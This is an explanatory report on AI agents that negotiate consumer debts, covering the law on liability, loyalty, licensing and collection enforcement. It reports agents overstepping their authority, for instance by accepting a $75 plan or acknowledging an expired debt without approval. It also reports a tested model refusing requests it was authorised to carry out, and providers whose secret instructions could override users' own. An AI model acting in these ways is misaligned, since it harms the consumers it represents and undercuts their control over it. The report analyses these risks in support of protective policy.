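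Dealing with so many people also gives the buyer a reason to be stubborn. It loses at most $500 by refusing a reasonable $500 offer from Ana, but if it accepts and agents for a thousand other debtors find out, they may all offer $500. Ana will negotiate this debt only once, so a reputation for toughness wouldn't help her.

The buyer can also learn the habits of a popular agent. Ríos and colleagues found that models' opening prices clustered at round numbers, particularly 50, even when the seller's costs differed. A better model would have different habits, which the buyer could also learn.

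The buyer decides which terms are available. The most generous terms in Wang and colleagues' benchmark would give Ana 30 percent off, leaving $1,680, and 24 months to pay. Even if she paid her entire $300 bank balance up front, she would owe about $58 a month, which is more than the $40 she can afford. No model could negotiate an affordable instalment plan within those terms, so it could only recognise this and decline.

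The power to sue probably matters most. If the buyer can still sue, and expects a lawsuit to bring in $1,000 on average and cost $300, it will refuse any settlement below $700. Ana can't pay more than $900, so a perfect negotiator could save her at most $200. A 12 percent better price, as in Anthropic's market, would save her about $100.

If the deadline for suing has passed, the buyer no longer has that power, so proof of the date of her last payment could be worth $700 or more to her. Even a basic agent can ask for that proof. A more capable agent can't change the date, but it might be better at noticing that the buyer's records contradict each other or at working out which state's time limit applies.

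### Which remedies would help

Hard limits are the simplest protection against a weak agent's worst errors. A small program outside the model could store Ana's limits of $500 at once or $40 a month and block the agent from accepting anything higher. Liang and Xu recommend automated profit checks of this kind for less capable models. The check is simple arithmetic, so a collector's arguments can't change the result.

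The program has to check every term, because a plan of $40 a month for five years stays within the monthly limit but repays the full $2,400. It also has to control how the agent accepts offers. Otherwise, the model could write "that works for us" in an email, which might bind Ana. But hard limits wouldn't help her get a price below the limit.

Asking Ana to confirm each deal catches other mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He would probably have rejected it if the agent had asked. But the same experiment suggests that people often can't tell a good price from a poor one, and someone desperate for the calls to stop may approve any deal.

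The confirmation screen should therefore show Ana the total cost, how much money she would have left each month after rent, and what happens if she misses a payment. It should also show the date of her last payment, or a clear warning that nobody has proved that date. Making her wait overnight to confirm would do her little harm, unless the offer is about to expire or the deadline for answering a lawsuit is close.

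Ana can use both of these protections without the buyer's cooperation, but an affordability floor would need a new rule. The rule would forbid collectors to agree to a payment plan that leaves the consumer with less than a set amount to live on, so it would also protect people who have no agent. Wang and colleagues used a similar test in their benchmark. They projected each debtor's income, spending and instalments, and counted a plan as a failure if it would leave the debtor with less than 500 yuan. People like Yang and colleagues' helpless debtors would gain the most from a floor, because they are quick to accept plans they can't keep up.

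An affordability floor has two drawbacks. The collector would need to see either the consumer's income or a credit counsellor's certificate that the plan meets the test. And if the rule bans a plan of $50 a month but still lets the debt buyer sue, the buyer may do so. The floor would therefore have to protect at least as much of the consumer's income after a judgment as before one.

Standard published offers would make negotiating skill much less important. The buyer could announce, for example, that anyone with a card debt more than four years old can settle it for 25 percent of the balance. Ana would pay $600 whether she used the best agent available, a poor one or none. Her agent would only have to find the offer and check that it applied to her. The offer should also state whether the buyer can still sue, or people might pay to avoid a lawsuit that the buyer can no longer bring.

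The published price might be higher than what a good negotiator can get now, because a debt buyer that has to give every discount to everyone will be slower to give one. A single price also shuts out people who can't pay it, so those who can prove hardship would need a cheaper option. Debt buyers might also copy each other's published prices, which would worry competition regulators. Even so, this remedy would do the most for consumers who don't know that their agent is weak.

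Giving everyone a strong agent is hard because it isn't clear what counts as strong. A general ranking of models wouldn't have predicted Qwen's poor results as a seller. Collectors can also train specialised models. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on simulated collections, and it reached agreement in 84 percent of cases, more often than every other model they tested except GPT-4o. Even if Ana had the same general model as the debt buyer, the buyer could still train its own version on years of recorded calls.

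Better access would still help people whose debts are too small for traditional services, which often require at least $10,000 of debt, according to Kikoff. The company says automation cut its servicing costs by more than 80 percent, which lets it include negotiation for its customers at no extra charge. A public body could help people choose among such services by testing consumers' agents as debtors against models trained to collect debts. It should publish how often each agent agreed to terms the debtor couldn't afford, along with the average discount.

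## Who answers when the consumer's agent errs or serves someone else?

Suppose Ana's agent emails the debt buyer that she accepts a plan of $75 a month, although she can afford only $40. Or suppose the debt is too old for the buyer to sue over, and the agent acknowledges in writing that she owes it. In both cases Ana will probably bear most of the loss, because software can make a contract for her, she has few ways to undo its mistakes, and the company that supplies it has usually disclaimed responsibility. Stricter rules cover debt settlement companies and people who give legal advice, but an AI service may fall outside some of them.

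### When software can bind a person

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model state law from 1999, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms or knew about them. An electronic agent is a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, which describes both Ana's agent and the buyer's voice agent. According to the act's official comment, the intention to make a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

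Every state except New York has adopted the act, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes. People in New York can still be bound by contracts their electronic agents make, because the federal E-SIGN Act also recognises such contracts as long as the agent's actions are legally attributable to the person being bound.

The uniform act applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from an exchange of emails. When the act applies, it treats what Ana's software does as something she did.

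Ana's best defence is that she told the agent to bring her any offers, not to accept them. If a human representative ignored that instruction, the buyer could hold Ana to the plan only if she had given the buyer reason to think the representative had authority, or if she went along with the deal afterwards. It is unsettled whether software can exceed its authority in the same way, or whether Ana is responsible for whatever her tool does. Her agent can reduce the risk by stating at the start of every conversation that only Ana can accept an offer. A buyer that then relied on "that works for us" would have a weak case. But if Ana pays the first $75 herself, she has probably approved the plan, even if the agent had no authority to accept it.

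The email about the old debt raises the same issue. If it ends with Ana's name, it may count as a signed acknowledgment. Ana could argue that she never authorised the agent to sign for her, but she would have to do so in court, after the buyer had sued.

### Undoing a mistake

Section 10 of the act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with the other side's software. Suppose Ana types $400 a month instead of $40 on the debt buyer's website. If the site gave her no chance to check or correct the figure, she can cancel the effect of the error. She must tell the buyer promptly, return anything she received, and not have benefited from it. The buyer can't remove this right in its terms, but it can prevent such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen.

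The right is poorly suited to mistakes made by Ana's own agent. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads section 10 broadly, as letting people out of deals that their agents made if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. The official comment, however, limits the right to human errors and leaves software errors to the ordinary law of mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes the practical effect of these provisions as largely untested and raises the question of whether an AI agent's deal is final before its user has had time to review it.

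Under the ordinary law of mistake, Ana's chances of getting out of a mistaken offer depend largely on what the buyer knew. An offer of $7,500 a month on a $2,400 debt is obviously an error, so the buyer can't hold her to it. An offer of $75 a month looks normal, unless her agent has already sent a budget showing that she has $40 left.

Section 10 also contains a stronger protection, but Ana has to arrange it in advance. If the two sides agree on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, the one that followed it can undo an error the procedure would have caught. In its first email, Ana's agent could propose that no plan takes effect until the buyer texts her and she replies "yes". If the buyer agrees and then skips the text, she should be able to cancel the $75 plan.

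### Who pays for the loss?

A business is normally responsible for what its AI system tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after booking. A Canadian tribunal ordered a refund and rejected the argument that the airline wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. Law professor Oren Bar-Gill, who describes the case in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic AI in Consumer Financial Services*, thinks the same principle should apply to AI agents. If the debt buyer's voice agent offers Ana half off by mistake, the debt buyer should normally have to honour the offer.

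The principle, applied evenly, makes Ana responsible for her agent too. But Air Canada could test its chatbot before customers used it and spread the cost of a refund over millions of tickets, while Ana can't do either.

Ana could try to recover her loss from the company that supplies the agent. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None accepted a duty of loyalty or care towards the user, and all shifted risk to the user through accuracy warnings, disclaimers and limits on liability. Paying for a better tier generally didn't change this. If a $5-a-month service limited its liability to a year's fees, Ana could recover at most $60 after an error that exposed her to a $2,400 lawsuit.

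Courts may not always enforce these terms. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a court might find a disclaimer unconscionable if it puts all the responsibility on the user. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* argues that a company that operates the agent as an intermediary is legally the user's agent, and may owe her a duty to act reasonably and competently. That argument helps Ana less if she runs the software herself. Treating the software as her tool makes it easier for a collector to talk to it, but also makes its errors look more like her own.

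The collector should pay if it caused the error or ignored a limit it knew about. If the debt buyer's voice agent gave a false date for Ana's last payment, she could sue under the FDCPA. But the debt buyer has done nothing wrong if it honestly proposes $75 and Ana's agent agrees.

That leaves the provider and Ana. The provider should pay when its agent breaks a clear instruction, because the provider can test the agent on thousands of simulated debts and block any deal above the user's limit. Ana should bear the loss if she approved the plan on a screen that showed its full cost. If the agent breaks an instruction for one customer in a thousand and the average loss is $500, compensation would cost the provider 50 cents per customer. At one in twenty, it would cost $25 per customer, and the service probably shouldn't be on the market.

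Either way, somebody has to prove what happened. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from AAA-ICDR, which runs arbitrations, anticipates disputes in which nobody can explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority. Ana should keep her own copy of her instructions and the agent's messages, because her claim may be against the agent's provider.

### Whose side is the provider on?

An agent can also follow every instruction and still serve someone else. Kikoff, for example, is a licensed lender that also negotiates debts. Any lender that does both has a reason to prefer a lump-sum settlement that the customer must borrow to pay, though this doesn't mean that Kikoff steers customers towards loans. If Ana borrowed $900 at 30 percent interest over two years, she would pay about $50 a month, which is more than she can afford, and about $300 of the total would be interest.

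A provider might also take a fee for referring her to a lender or a bankruptcy lawyer, or sell data about people in financial trouble. Consumer Reports' *Students at Carnegie Mellon University Present Agentic AI Concept* describes FairPlay, a bill-negotiating agent that would argue for consumers against businesses and also give businesses anonymised data about customers' problems. The students who designed it expected both sides to benefit. In debt collection, however, even anonymised data could show a debt buyer how many people give in after a second refusal.

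The law handles such conflicts by imposing a duty of loyalty on trustees, lawyers and other fiduciaries, who must put someone else's interests before their own. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) would extend this duty to AI developers, barring design choices that put their interest in revenue or engagement ahead of users' welfare. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would require a provider with a conflict of interest to disclose it, remove it or refuse to serve the user, and would bar the provider from selling or using her information in ways that harm her. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a company can create a conflict users can't see by giving its agent secret instructions that override theirs.

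A duty of loyalty would help Ana most by requiring the agent to tell her to pay nothing when the debt is too old, even if the provider earns money only when she settles. The duty would not allow the agent to lie to the debt buyer for her, because it does not extend to unlawful acts.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes the duty for both the developers of AI models and the companies that turn them into agents, especially in areas such as finance. It argues that disclosure alone is too weak because users never see the options their agents rejected. It also describes Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill that would require providers to register with the FTC and bar agents from benefiting at their users' expense. The bill was still a discussion draft in August 2026. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*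 complains that agents now get "more data, more trust, more access, and even less responsibility".

The main objection is that requiring loyalty would make free services unviable. An agent costs money to run, and if the provider can't earn it from lenders, advertisers or data buyers, the user has to pay. Greenwood accepts that full exposure to agency law might be commercially unworkable and proposes that providers instead promise specific duties by contract. Legal software companies already accept limited duties of this kind so that lawyers can use their products without losing confidentiality. But those companies charge law firms, so their experience doesn't show that a free app for people in debt could afford to make the same promises.

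Nonprofit credit counselling, which creditors help fund through "fair share" contributions, is a closer comparison. Washington State generally bans debt adjusters, who manage or negotiate people's debts for a fee, from taking money from anyone except the consumer or someone acting for her, but it allows these contributions to nonprofits. Low-cost help with an open conflict of interest has therefore existed for a long time. But Brenner (2026), in *Indebted Americans need help, not restrictions on settlement services*, argues that new rules on debt relief should not exempt services that have historically put lenders' priorities first.

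A workable duty could let a free service sell other products but forbid it to earn more from one outcome of Ana's debt than from another. The service could charge a monthly fee for a credit-building account, but it could not take a commission on the loan that funds her settlement or sell her data. Some free services would close under this rule, but mainly those that depended on steering their users.

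It isn't clear how well instructions alone would make an agent loyal. Greenwood tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in 40 consumer scenarios after giving it a contract that spelled out its duties. A second model judged its behaviour acceptable in 33. In the failures that Greenwood highlights, the model refused requests that it had authority to carry out. Only two scenarios tested whether a payment from a vendor would sway the model. It passed both, but two cases are far too few to rely on.

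### Paying for help before it arrives

The federal government already regulates one conflict between debtors and their representatives. Since 2010, the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule has barred a company that sells debt relief by phone from taking a fee until it has settled or otherwise changed the terms of at least one debt, the customer has agreed to the new terms, and she has made at least one payment under them. If she has enrolled several debts, the company can collect only the part of its fee for the debt it settled.

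Before the ban, many debt settlement companies told customers to stop paying their creditors and save the money for a settlement. The companies took their fees from those savings first. In 2010, undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office called 20 companies and found that 17 collected fees before settling any debt. Some said that all of a customer's payments would go to fees for up to four months. Meanwhile, interest accumulated and creditors could sue, so a customer who dropped out could end up owing more than when she joined.

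The ban didn't end the practice. In January 2024, the CFPB and seven state attorneys general sued Strategic Financial Solutions and related businesses, alleging that they had taken more than $100 million in illegal fees from people in debt. According to the complaint, customers thought they were hiring law firms, but those firms did little, and the company's negotiators, who weren't lawyers, handled the debts. The companies sent notaries to meet customers and relied on the rule's exemption for face-to-face sales. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against them in March 2024.

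An AI service might avoid the rule more easily, because signing up customers in an app, without a sales call, probably isn't telemarketing. The service could then charge $5 a month for years without settling any debts. Each customer would lose much less than in the older schemes, but a subscription gives the provider little reason to settle the debts.

The fee ban stops companies from charging when they get no results, but it doesn't make them loyal to the consumer. Suppose a company charges 20 percent of whatever it saves Ana on her $2,400 debt, and she can raise only $900. If it settles for $900, she owes another $300 in fees, which she doesn't have. She could cover both the settlement and the fee only if the settlement was $525 or less. The company also earns nothing if it tells her that the debt is too old and she shouldn't pay.

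### The "robot lawyer"

The FTC's case against DoNotPay shows what federal law can do about an automated representative that performs badly. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features.

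DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, from January 2025, requires it to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, it may not claim that its service works like a human lawyer, or performs as well as any other professional, unless it has reliable evidence from objective tests, conducted by qualified people using methods that the profession accepts as accurate. The FTC approved the order 5–0. Ferguson, then a commissioner, wrote that customers had wasted their money on "wholly inadequate legal advice" and had probably relied on ineffective legal documents.

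The order regulates what DoNotPay claims but doesn't require its advice to be right. A provider that advertises an agent which "negotiates like an expert" should expect to need test results to support the claim, while one that promises nothing and warns users to check everything faces much less risk from this kind of case. In a related criticism, Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that the FTC's AI cases have targeted exaggerated marketing and not the conflicts of interest between providers and users.

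### Licences for negotiators

States regulate debt adjusters more directly. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1599* (2025), which proposed to amend the state's debt adjusting law, shows that the law was already strict. The existing law limited a debt adjuster's total fee to 15 percent of the debts, or $360 in Ana's case. Debt adjusters could not lend money, pay for referrals or take most payments from third parties. They also could not tell outsiders who their customers were, except as needed to get a creditor's cooperation. These rules cover much of what a duty of loyalty would require, and violations are easier to prove than a breach of that duty.

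But the law exempted businesses operating under state lending laws. A licensed lender that also negotiated debts might therefore escape the ban on lending to the people it negotiated for, even though the ban seems designed to prevent that conflict of interest.

The bill would have required debt adjusters and debt settlement companies to hold a licence and post a bond of up to $50,000, and would have added the federal conditions on settlement fees to state law. It would also have barred settlement companies from holding a power of attorney to settle a consumer's debt. That rule would allow Ana's arrangement, in which the agent negotiates and she accepts, but not a service with authority to close deals for her.

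Lawyers are often exempt from these laws, and several recent cases concern companies that work through law firms. Law360's *Debt Co. Says Conn. Can't 'Second Guess' Law Firm Work* reports that a company that services a debt adjustment law firm asked a judge to block a Connecticut action seeking $100,000 for each alleged licensing violation. Law360's *Law Firm Hit With NJ Claims For Alleged Debt Relief Scheme* reports that consumers in New Jersey accuse a law firm of adjusting debts without a licence, charging illegal fees and withholding their money. These are allegations, but they suggest that a lawyer's involvement doesn't guarantee that a service is safe.

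### Who may give Ana legal advice?

Washington's law also barred debt adjusters from giving legal advice, and most states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give it. This is a problem for any consumer's agent, because the most useful thing it can tell Ana is that the buyer has lost the right to sue her, and telling her that means applying the law to her particular facts.

*Upsolve v. James* tested such a ban. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train people who aren't lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers facing debt collection lawsuits. The state publishes a one-page form on which a defendant can tick defences such as "It is not my debt". Upsolve's advocates would have followed a 12-page guide to help each person decide which boxes to tick. Upsolve sued in 2022, arguing that the ban violated its freedom of speech, and won an order protecting the programme. In September 2025, a federal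 appeals court cancelled that order because the lower court had applied too strict a test to the state's law.

Upsolve lost the case in the trial court six months later. Kaplan (2026), in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*, held that New York may require a licence even for free advice on a simple form. He reasoned that the risks of incompetent or dishonest advice are near their highest when somebody faces a lawsuit. He also thought the ban on unlicensed advice was narrow enough, because it stopped Upsolve only from advising particular people about their own cases, and Upsolve could still publish its whole guide online. Lighter training requirements might protect the public too, but the test he had to apply left that choice to the state.

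On March 30, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the appeals court's 2025 decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). Upsolve has since returned to the appeals court to challenge the dismissal. The Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, describes the main issue as whether the state must produce evidence that such advice harms anyone.

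Kaplan's ruling doesn't mention AI, but his distinction matters for AI agents. A website that explains every defence is like the published guide. An agent that asks Ana when she last paid, looks up her state's deadline and tells her which box to tick does what Upsolve's advocates wanted to do. New York might treat the company behind such an agent as practising law without a licence. Other states may be more lenient. Texas has exempted legal software since 1999, as long as it carries a clear statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

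A lawyer also offers Ana confidentiality that software may not. Greenwood describes two federal rulings from 2026. In one, a criminal defendant could not keep secret the material he had prepared with Claude on his own initiative. In the other, the court protected material that a person without a lawyer had prepared with AI for a lawsuit. If the buyer sues Ana, it may ask for what she told her agent, and she can't be sure that the court will refuse the request.

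### Is bad advice worse than no advice?

The case for the licensing ban would be stronger if people could get lawyers instead. Kaplan cites estimates from lawyers, judges and consumer advocates that 60 to 95 percent of people sued over consumer debts lose by default. Upsolve's complaint put the share without a lawyer at more than 90 percent. The Cato Institute's *Upsolve v. James* argues that lawyers have historically promoted these bans to limit competition, and that the bans suppress the help debtors need. But lawyers' self-interest doesn't prove that advice from others is safe, so it matters how often AI gets the law wrong.

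Published tests of legal AI have mostly used questions that lawyers ask. In 2024, Stanford researchers found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three legal products with lawyers on about 200 research questions. The AI products scored 74 to 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

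Neither test measured how well a chatbot helps a frightened person with incomplete records. To advise Ana, a model has to recognize that its only payment date came from the buyer and request proof before calculating anything. A model that gives every state's deadline correctly could still fail to do this.

How much harm a mistake does also depends on what would have happened without the advice. Suppose a debt buyer sues 100 people for $2,400 each. Without help, all of them would ignore the summons, although 20 have a complete defence. If an AI system helps 16 of those 20 to raise it, they save a total of $38,400. The other four would have lost by default anyway. Most people who would otherwise ignore a summons therefore have little to lose from imperfect help, but some could end up worse off. For example, a person who files an answer but forgets to object that she never properly received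 the summons gives up that defence.

Now suppose 100 other people each owe $2,400 on debts that are too old to sue over, and would have ignored the letters if they had no agent. If an agent acknowledges the debt for five of them in a state where that revives it, it leaves them worse off than having no agent, because it exposes them to a total of $12,000 in claims they could otherwise have defeated.

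Kaplan considered the risk greatest when someone faces a lawsuit. For people who would otherwise default, the risk is greater earlier, when an agent can make an unenforceable debt enforceable. States could therefore allow tested software and trained advocates to help with answer forms, and hold providers responsible for what their agents admit or promise before a lawsuit. Ana's agent needs little freedom to help her fill in a form, but it should never acknowledge a debt without her explicit approval.

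## Who enforces the rules, and what does the record show?

Federal agencies, states and cities can enforce Ana's rights against the debt buyer, and she can also sue. But the main federal agency has largely withdrawn from this work, so more depends on states and private lawsuits. As of early December 2026, no public authority appears to have brought an action over what a collector's AI agent said or did. Federal courts hear a lawsuit only if the consumer suffered a real injury, so Ana may have a weaker case if her own agent takes every call.

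### What people complain about

The CFPB's latest annual report on the FDCPA came out in November 2025 and covers 2024. Debts that people said they didn't owe were the most common subject of complaints, at 45 percent, followed by written notices. Nearly half of the people who complained about written notices said the notice didn't disclose that it was an attempt to collect a debt, and 29 percent said it didn't contain enough information to verify the debt.

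Among complaints about false statements, 91 percent were about the wrong amount and 5 percent were about collectors who posed as lawyers or officials. Complaints about negative or legal action made up 7 percent of the total. Of these, 14 percent were about threats to sue over an old debt, and 11 percent came from people who said they were sued without proper notice.

A voice agent that never uses abusive language would prevent some complaints, but such language accounted for only a tenth of complaints about how collectors communicate. The agent would not correct a wrong name or balance in the file. That problem may be growing, since the CFPB reports that in 2025 complaints from people who didn't know what kind of debt was being collected were 240 percent above the monthly average for the previous two years.

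Complaints don't measure what share of accounts in collections are wrong, but even a low error rate matters more when calls are automated. Suppose a debt buyer has 100,000 accounts and 2 percent of them, or 2,000, name the wrong person. Clerks who make 2,000 calls a day would reach about 40 of those people on the first day, and their protests might prompt the buyer to check the file. Voice agents could call all 2,000 wrongly named people that day, before anyone had read a dispute.

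The card issuers that gave debt buyers the wrong deadlines for suing made the same error on thousands of debts they sold. Their records put the limitation period at ten years when it was five, and for some of the debts it had already run out. If Ana's account were one of them, a voice agent could repeat the error and tell her that the buyer had another five and a half years to sue, when it really had six months.

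### What federal agencies found

The CFPB learned of that error through an examination, in which its staff inspect a company's records, calls and procedures. Examiners usually get the company to fix the problems they find without naming it publicly or going to court.

In findings published in 2024, examiners reported that collectors had placed more than 100 calls to consumers who had asked them to stop. The weekly number of calls was low enough to be presumed compliant under Regulation F, but examiners concluded that ignoring the request overcame that presumption. A voice agent that counts calls correctly could make the same mistake if it isn't programmed to stop calling when asked.

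Examiners also found failures in conversations that a machine could repeat. Collectors' staff kept talking about the debt after consumers said they were driving, at work, or in church without a wallet. Some collectors knew a validation notice had come back undelivered but didn't provide the information again after they reached the consumer by phone. Companies that communicated on collectors' behalf failed to disclose that their calls and texts came from a debt collector. This last finding matters for firms that rent voice agents from a startup, because examiners expected collectors to supervise their suppliers.

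Public enforcement was much rarer. In 2024, the FTC was the only federal agency to announce an action under the FDCPA. It sued Consumer Impact Recovery, a Georgia operation that allegedly threatened people with arrest and lawsuits over debts that didn't exist or weren't legally collectible. The FTC estimates that thousands of people paid the operation more than $7.6 million in total. The FTC also mailed 1,625 refund checks worth more than $540,000 in two older cases.

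The law firm Goodwin, which uses a broader count, tracked 16 debt collection actions in 2024 and nine in 2025. Its *Debt Collection and Debt Settlement* (2026) reports that the FTC brought six of the nine, and that those six focused on student loan debt relief schemes and invented debts. A case against an otherwise lawful collector whose AI repeats errors from a bad file would be different.

The lack of enforcement action over AI agents is weak evidence that they behave well. An agency has to learn that the caller was a machine before it can act, and the subjects listed in the CFPB's complaint reports don't separate AI callers from human ones.

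### The federal retreat

In April 2025, the CFPB directed its staff to conduct fewer examinations, defer to state regulators and concentrate on banks, according to Fox Rothschild's *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization*. Most debt collectors aren't banks.

The GAO reported in December 2026 that the CFPB had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. The CFPB had started one new case since setting its new priorities, down from between eight and 56 a year. These figures cover all consumer finance. The agency also lost almost 40 percent of its staff between January 2025 and July 2026, and a plan to cut its workforce by two-thirds is in litigation. The CFPB told the GAO that the changes were meant to reduce regulatory burden and respect the limits of its authority.

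A separate proposal would reduce the number of debt collectors that the CFPB can examine. The agency currently supervises those with more than $10 million in annual revenue from consumer debt collection, which is roughly 200 to 250 of the industry's 2,500 to 3,000 firms, depending on which of two data sources is used. In August 2025 it asked for comments on a higher threshold, and CFPB's *Defining Larger Participants of the Consumer Debt Collection Market* (2025) estimates how much of the industry would remain under supervision.

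| Revenue threshold | Firms supervised | Share of industry revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 100–125 | 55–70% |
| $50 million | 60–90 | 41–58% |
| $100 million | 11–64 | 18–51% |

The case for a higher threshold is that examinations burden smaller firms. About half of the supervised collectors have revenue between $10 million and $25 million, and most of these are small businesses under federal standards. Consumer groups replied that the change would encourage risky behaviour and leave problems undetected, particularly among military families and people in rural areas (NCLC, 2025). The CFPB does not appear to have gone beyond the request for comments.

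Automation strengthens the consumer groups' argument. Revenue was a reasonable measure of a collector's reach when making more calls required more clerks. Now a firm with $8 million in revenue and a voice agent can call as many people as a much larger firm, and it already falls below the present threshold.

The CFPB's decision in August 2026 to stop publishing complaint narratives has also taken away the public's best means of spotting new problems. Berry reported that the agency made the decision because it considers the narratives one-sided. According to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*, the agency is dropping its data visualisations too, and consumer advocates warn that patterns of misconduct will be harder to see. ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) notes that the complaints had long shown the public people's troubles with companies, including debt collectors.

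The CFPB has a point, since nobody had proved most of these accounts, but a complaint like "the robot wouldn't let me speak to anyone" is useful even before it is proved. If 300 people described the same voice agent in those words, a reporter or state investigator would know which agent to investigate. They would learn much less from a count of 300 complaints about "communication tactics."

### How much of the rulebook is left?

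On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including FDCPA advisory opinions on medical debt, expired debts and fees for paying by phone or online, according to NCLC. NCLC points out that the withdrawal changed neither the FDCPA nor Regulation F. The ban on suing over expired debts therefore still stands, and courts may still find the withdrawn reasoning persuasive. In *Glover v. Ocwen*, decided three months before the withdrawal, the Eleventh Circuit relied on the statute's text to hold that a collector couldn't charge extra for payments by phone unless the mortgage or state law allowed it. A voice agent that adds a $5 fee to Ana's card payment would face the same objection.

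The agency has also withdrawn a court brief arguing that collectors are liable for false statements even if they didn't intend to deceive. But courts have generally read the FDCPA that way, subject to the defence for honest mistakes. Liability without intent matters for AI voice agents because a consumer could rarely prove that anyone intended a particular false statement.

The Supreme Court made a larger change in June 2024, when *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the 40-year-old rule that courts must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, so a collector can argue that eight calls a week aren't harassment, and a consumer can argue that six are, despite Regulation F's presumptions.

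*Loper Bright* also requires courts to respect a law that gives an agency power to write rules, however, and Congress gave the CFPB that power over debt collection in 2010. Regulation F's seven-call presumption is therefore easier to defend in court than the official commentary, which mostly explains how the agency interprets its own rule and the statute.

The decision also makes it harder to settle whether Ana's agent is a tool or a third party. Before 2024, the CFPB could have issued a formal interpretation that courts had to follow if it was reasonable. It could still issue one, but judges in Florida and Illinois might disagree about whether it is persuasive. A collector that operates nationally would then still need the consumer's direct consent.

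### States and cities

States can act without the CFPB. They can enforce their own collection and licensing laws, and sue most nonbank companies under the federal ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. Licensing gives a state unusual leverage over an automated collector, because losing the licence would stop all the collector's calls into that state at once.

Some states have increased these powers. New York's FAIR Business Practices Act, signed in December 2025, allows the state attorney general to pursue unfair and abusive business practices as well as deceptive ones. California has required debt collectors to hold a licence since 2022. Massachusetts already enforces its stricter limit on calls.

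New York City's February 2026 debt collection rule, whose effective date may still change, followed a 2024 version that the city postponed more than once. The 2024 version limited collectors to three contact attempts in seven days across all channels. A limit across all channels works better for regulating automated collection than Regulation F's call limit, because a collector can't switch to texts after using up its calls.

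Colorado passed an act on automated decisions in 2024 but postponed it the following year, before it took effect. As first passed, the act required companies to guard against discrimination when AI helps decide whether someone gets a financial or lending service, or on what terms. If software offers Ana 20 percent off her debt and her neighbour 50 percent, she might argue that the discount is one of those terms. The debt buyer would reply that it is collecting a debt, not providing her with a service. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so Ana couldn't make that argument in court herself.

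State enforcement is uneven, and a state with three investigators may never listen to a voice agent's calls. Reduced federal involvement makes state enforcement harder. According to the GAO, the CFPB now intends to leave companies to states that have and use "ample authority", but it hasn't defined the term or identified the companies. It has also stopped taking part in multistate examinations and withdrawn from joint enforcement with states.

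### What a lawsuit is worth

Lawsuits are far rarer than complaints. In 2025 the CFPB received about 85 debt collection complaints for every FDCPA suit that consumers filed.

Under the FDCPA, a consumer can recover up to $1,000 in statutory damages without proving a loss. Most courts apply that limit to the whole lawsuit, so the maximum is the same for a hundred unlawful calls as for one. In a class action, class members other than the named plaintiffs share at most $500,000 or 1 percent of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. If a debt buyer worth $20 million made the same false statement to 100,000 people, the cap would be $200,000, or $2 each. Congress set these amounts in 1977 and hasn't raised them for inflation.

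The consumer's legal fees are often a bigger threat, because a losing collector has to pay them. In *Woodward v. Credit Service International* (2025), a consumer's lawyer asked to be paid for 72.4 hours at $450 an hour, or about $32,600. The Eighth Circuit upheld the lower court's decision to award only 34.5 hours at $350, or about $12,100. That is still roughly a hundred times what the debt buyer paid for Ana's account, but cuts like this can make lawyers less willing to take small cases.

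Ana also has only one year from the violation to sue, even if she discovers it later, so her agent should tell her about a probable violation when it happens. She shouldn't ignore a collection lawsuit in the hope of suing a debt buyer afterwards. In *Delgado v. Midland Credit Management* (2025), a consumer argued that a debt buyer had tried to collect a debt it didn't own. The Eighth Circuit rejected the claim because a Minnesota court had already entered a default judgment for the buyer, after reviewing its proof of ownership.

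### When is an injury real enough?

To sue in federal court, a consumer needs standing, which requires an injury the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that breaking a federal statute doesn't automatically injure anyone. The consumer must show a concrete harm, such as lost money or a harm closely related to one that courts have traditionally recognised.

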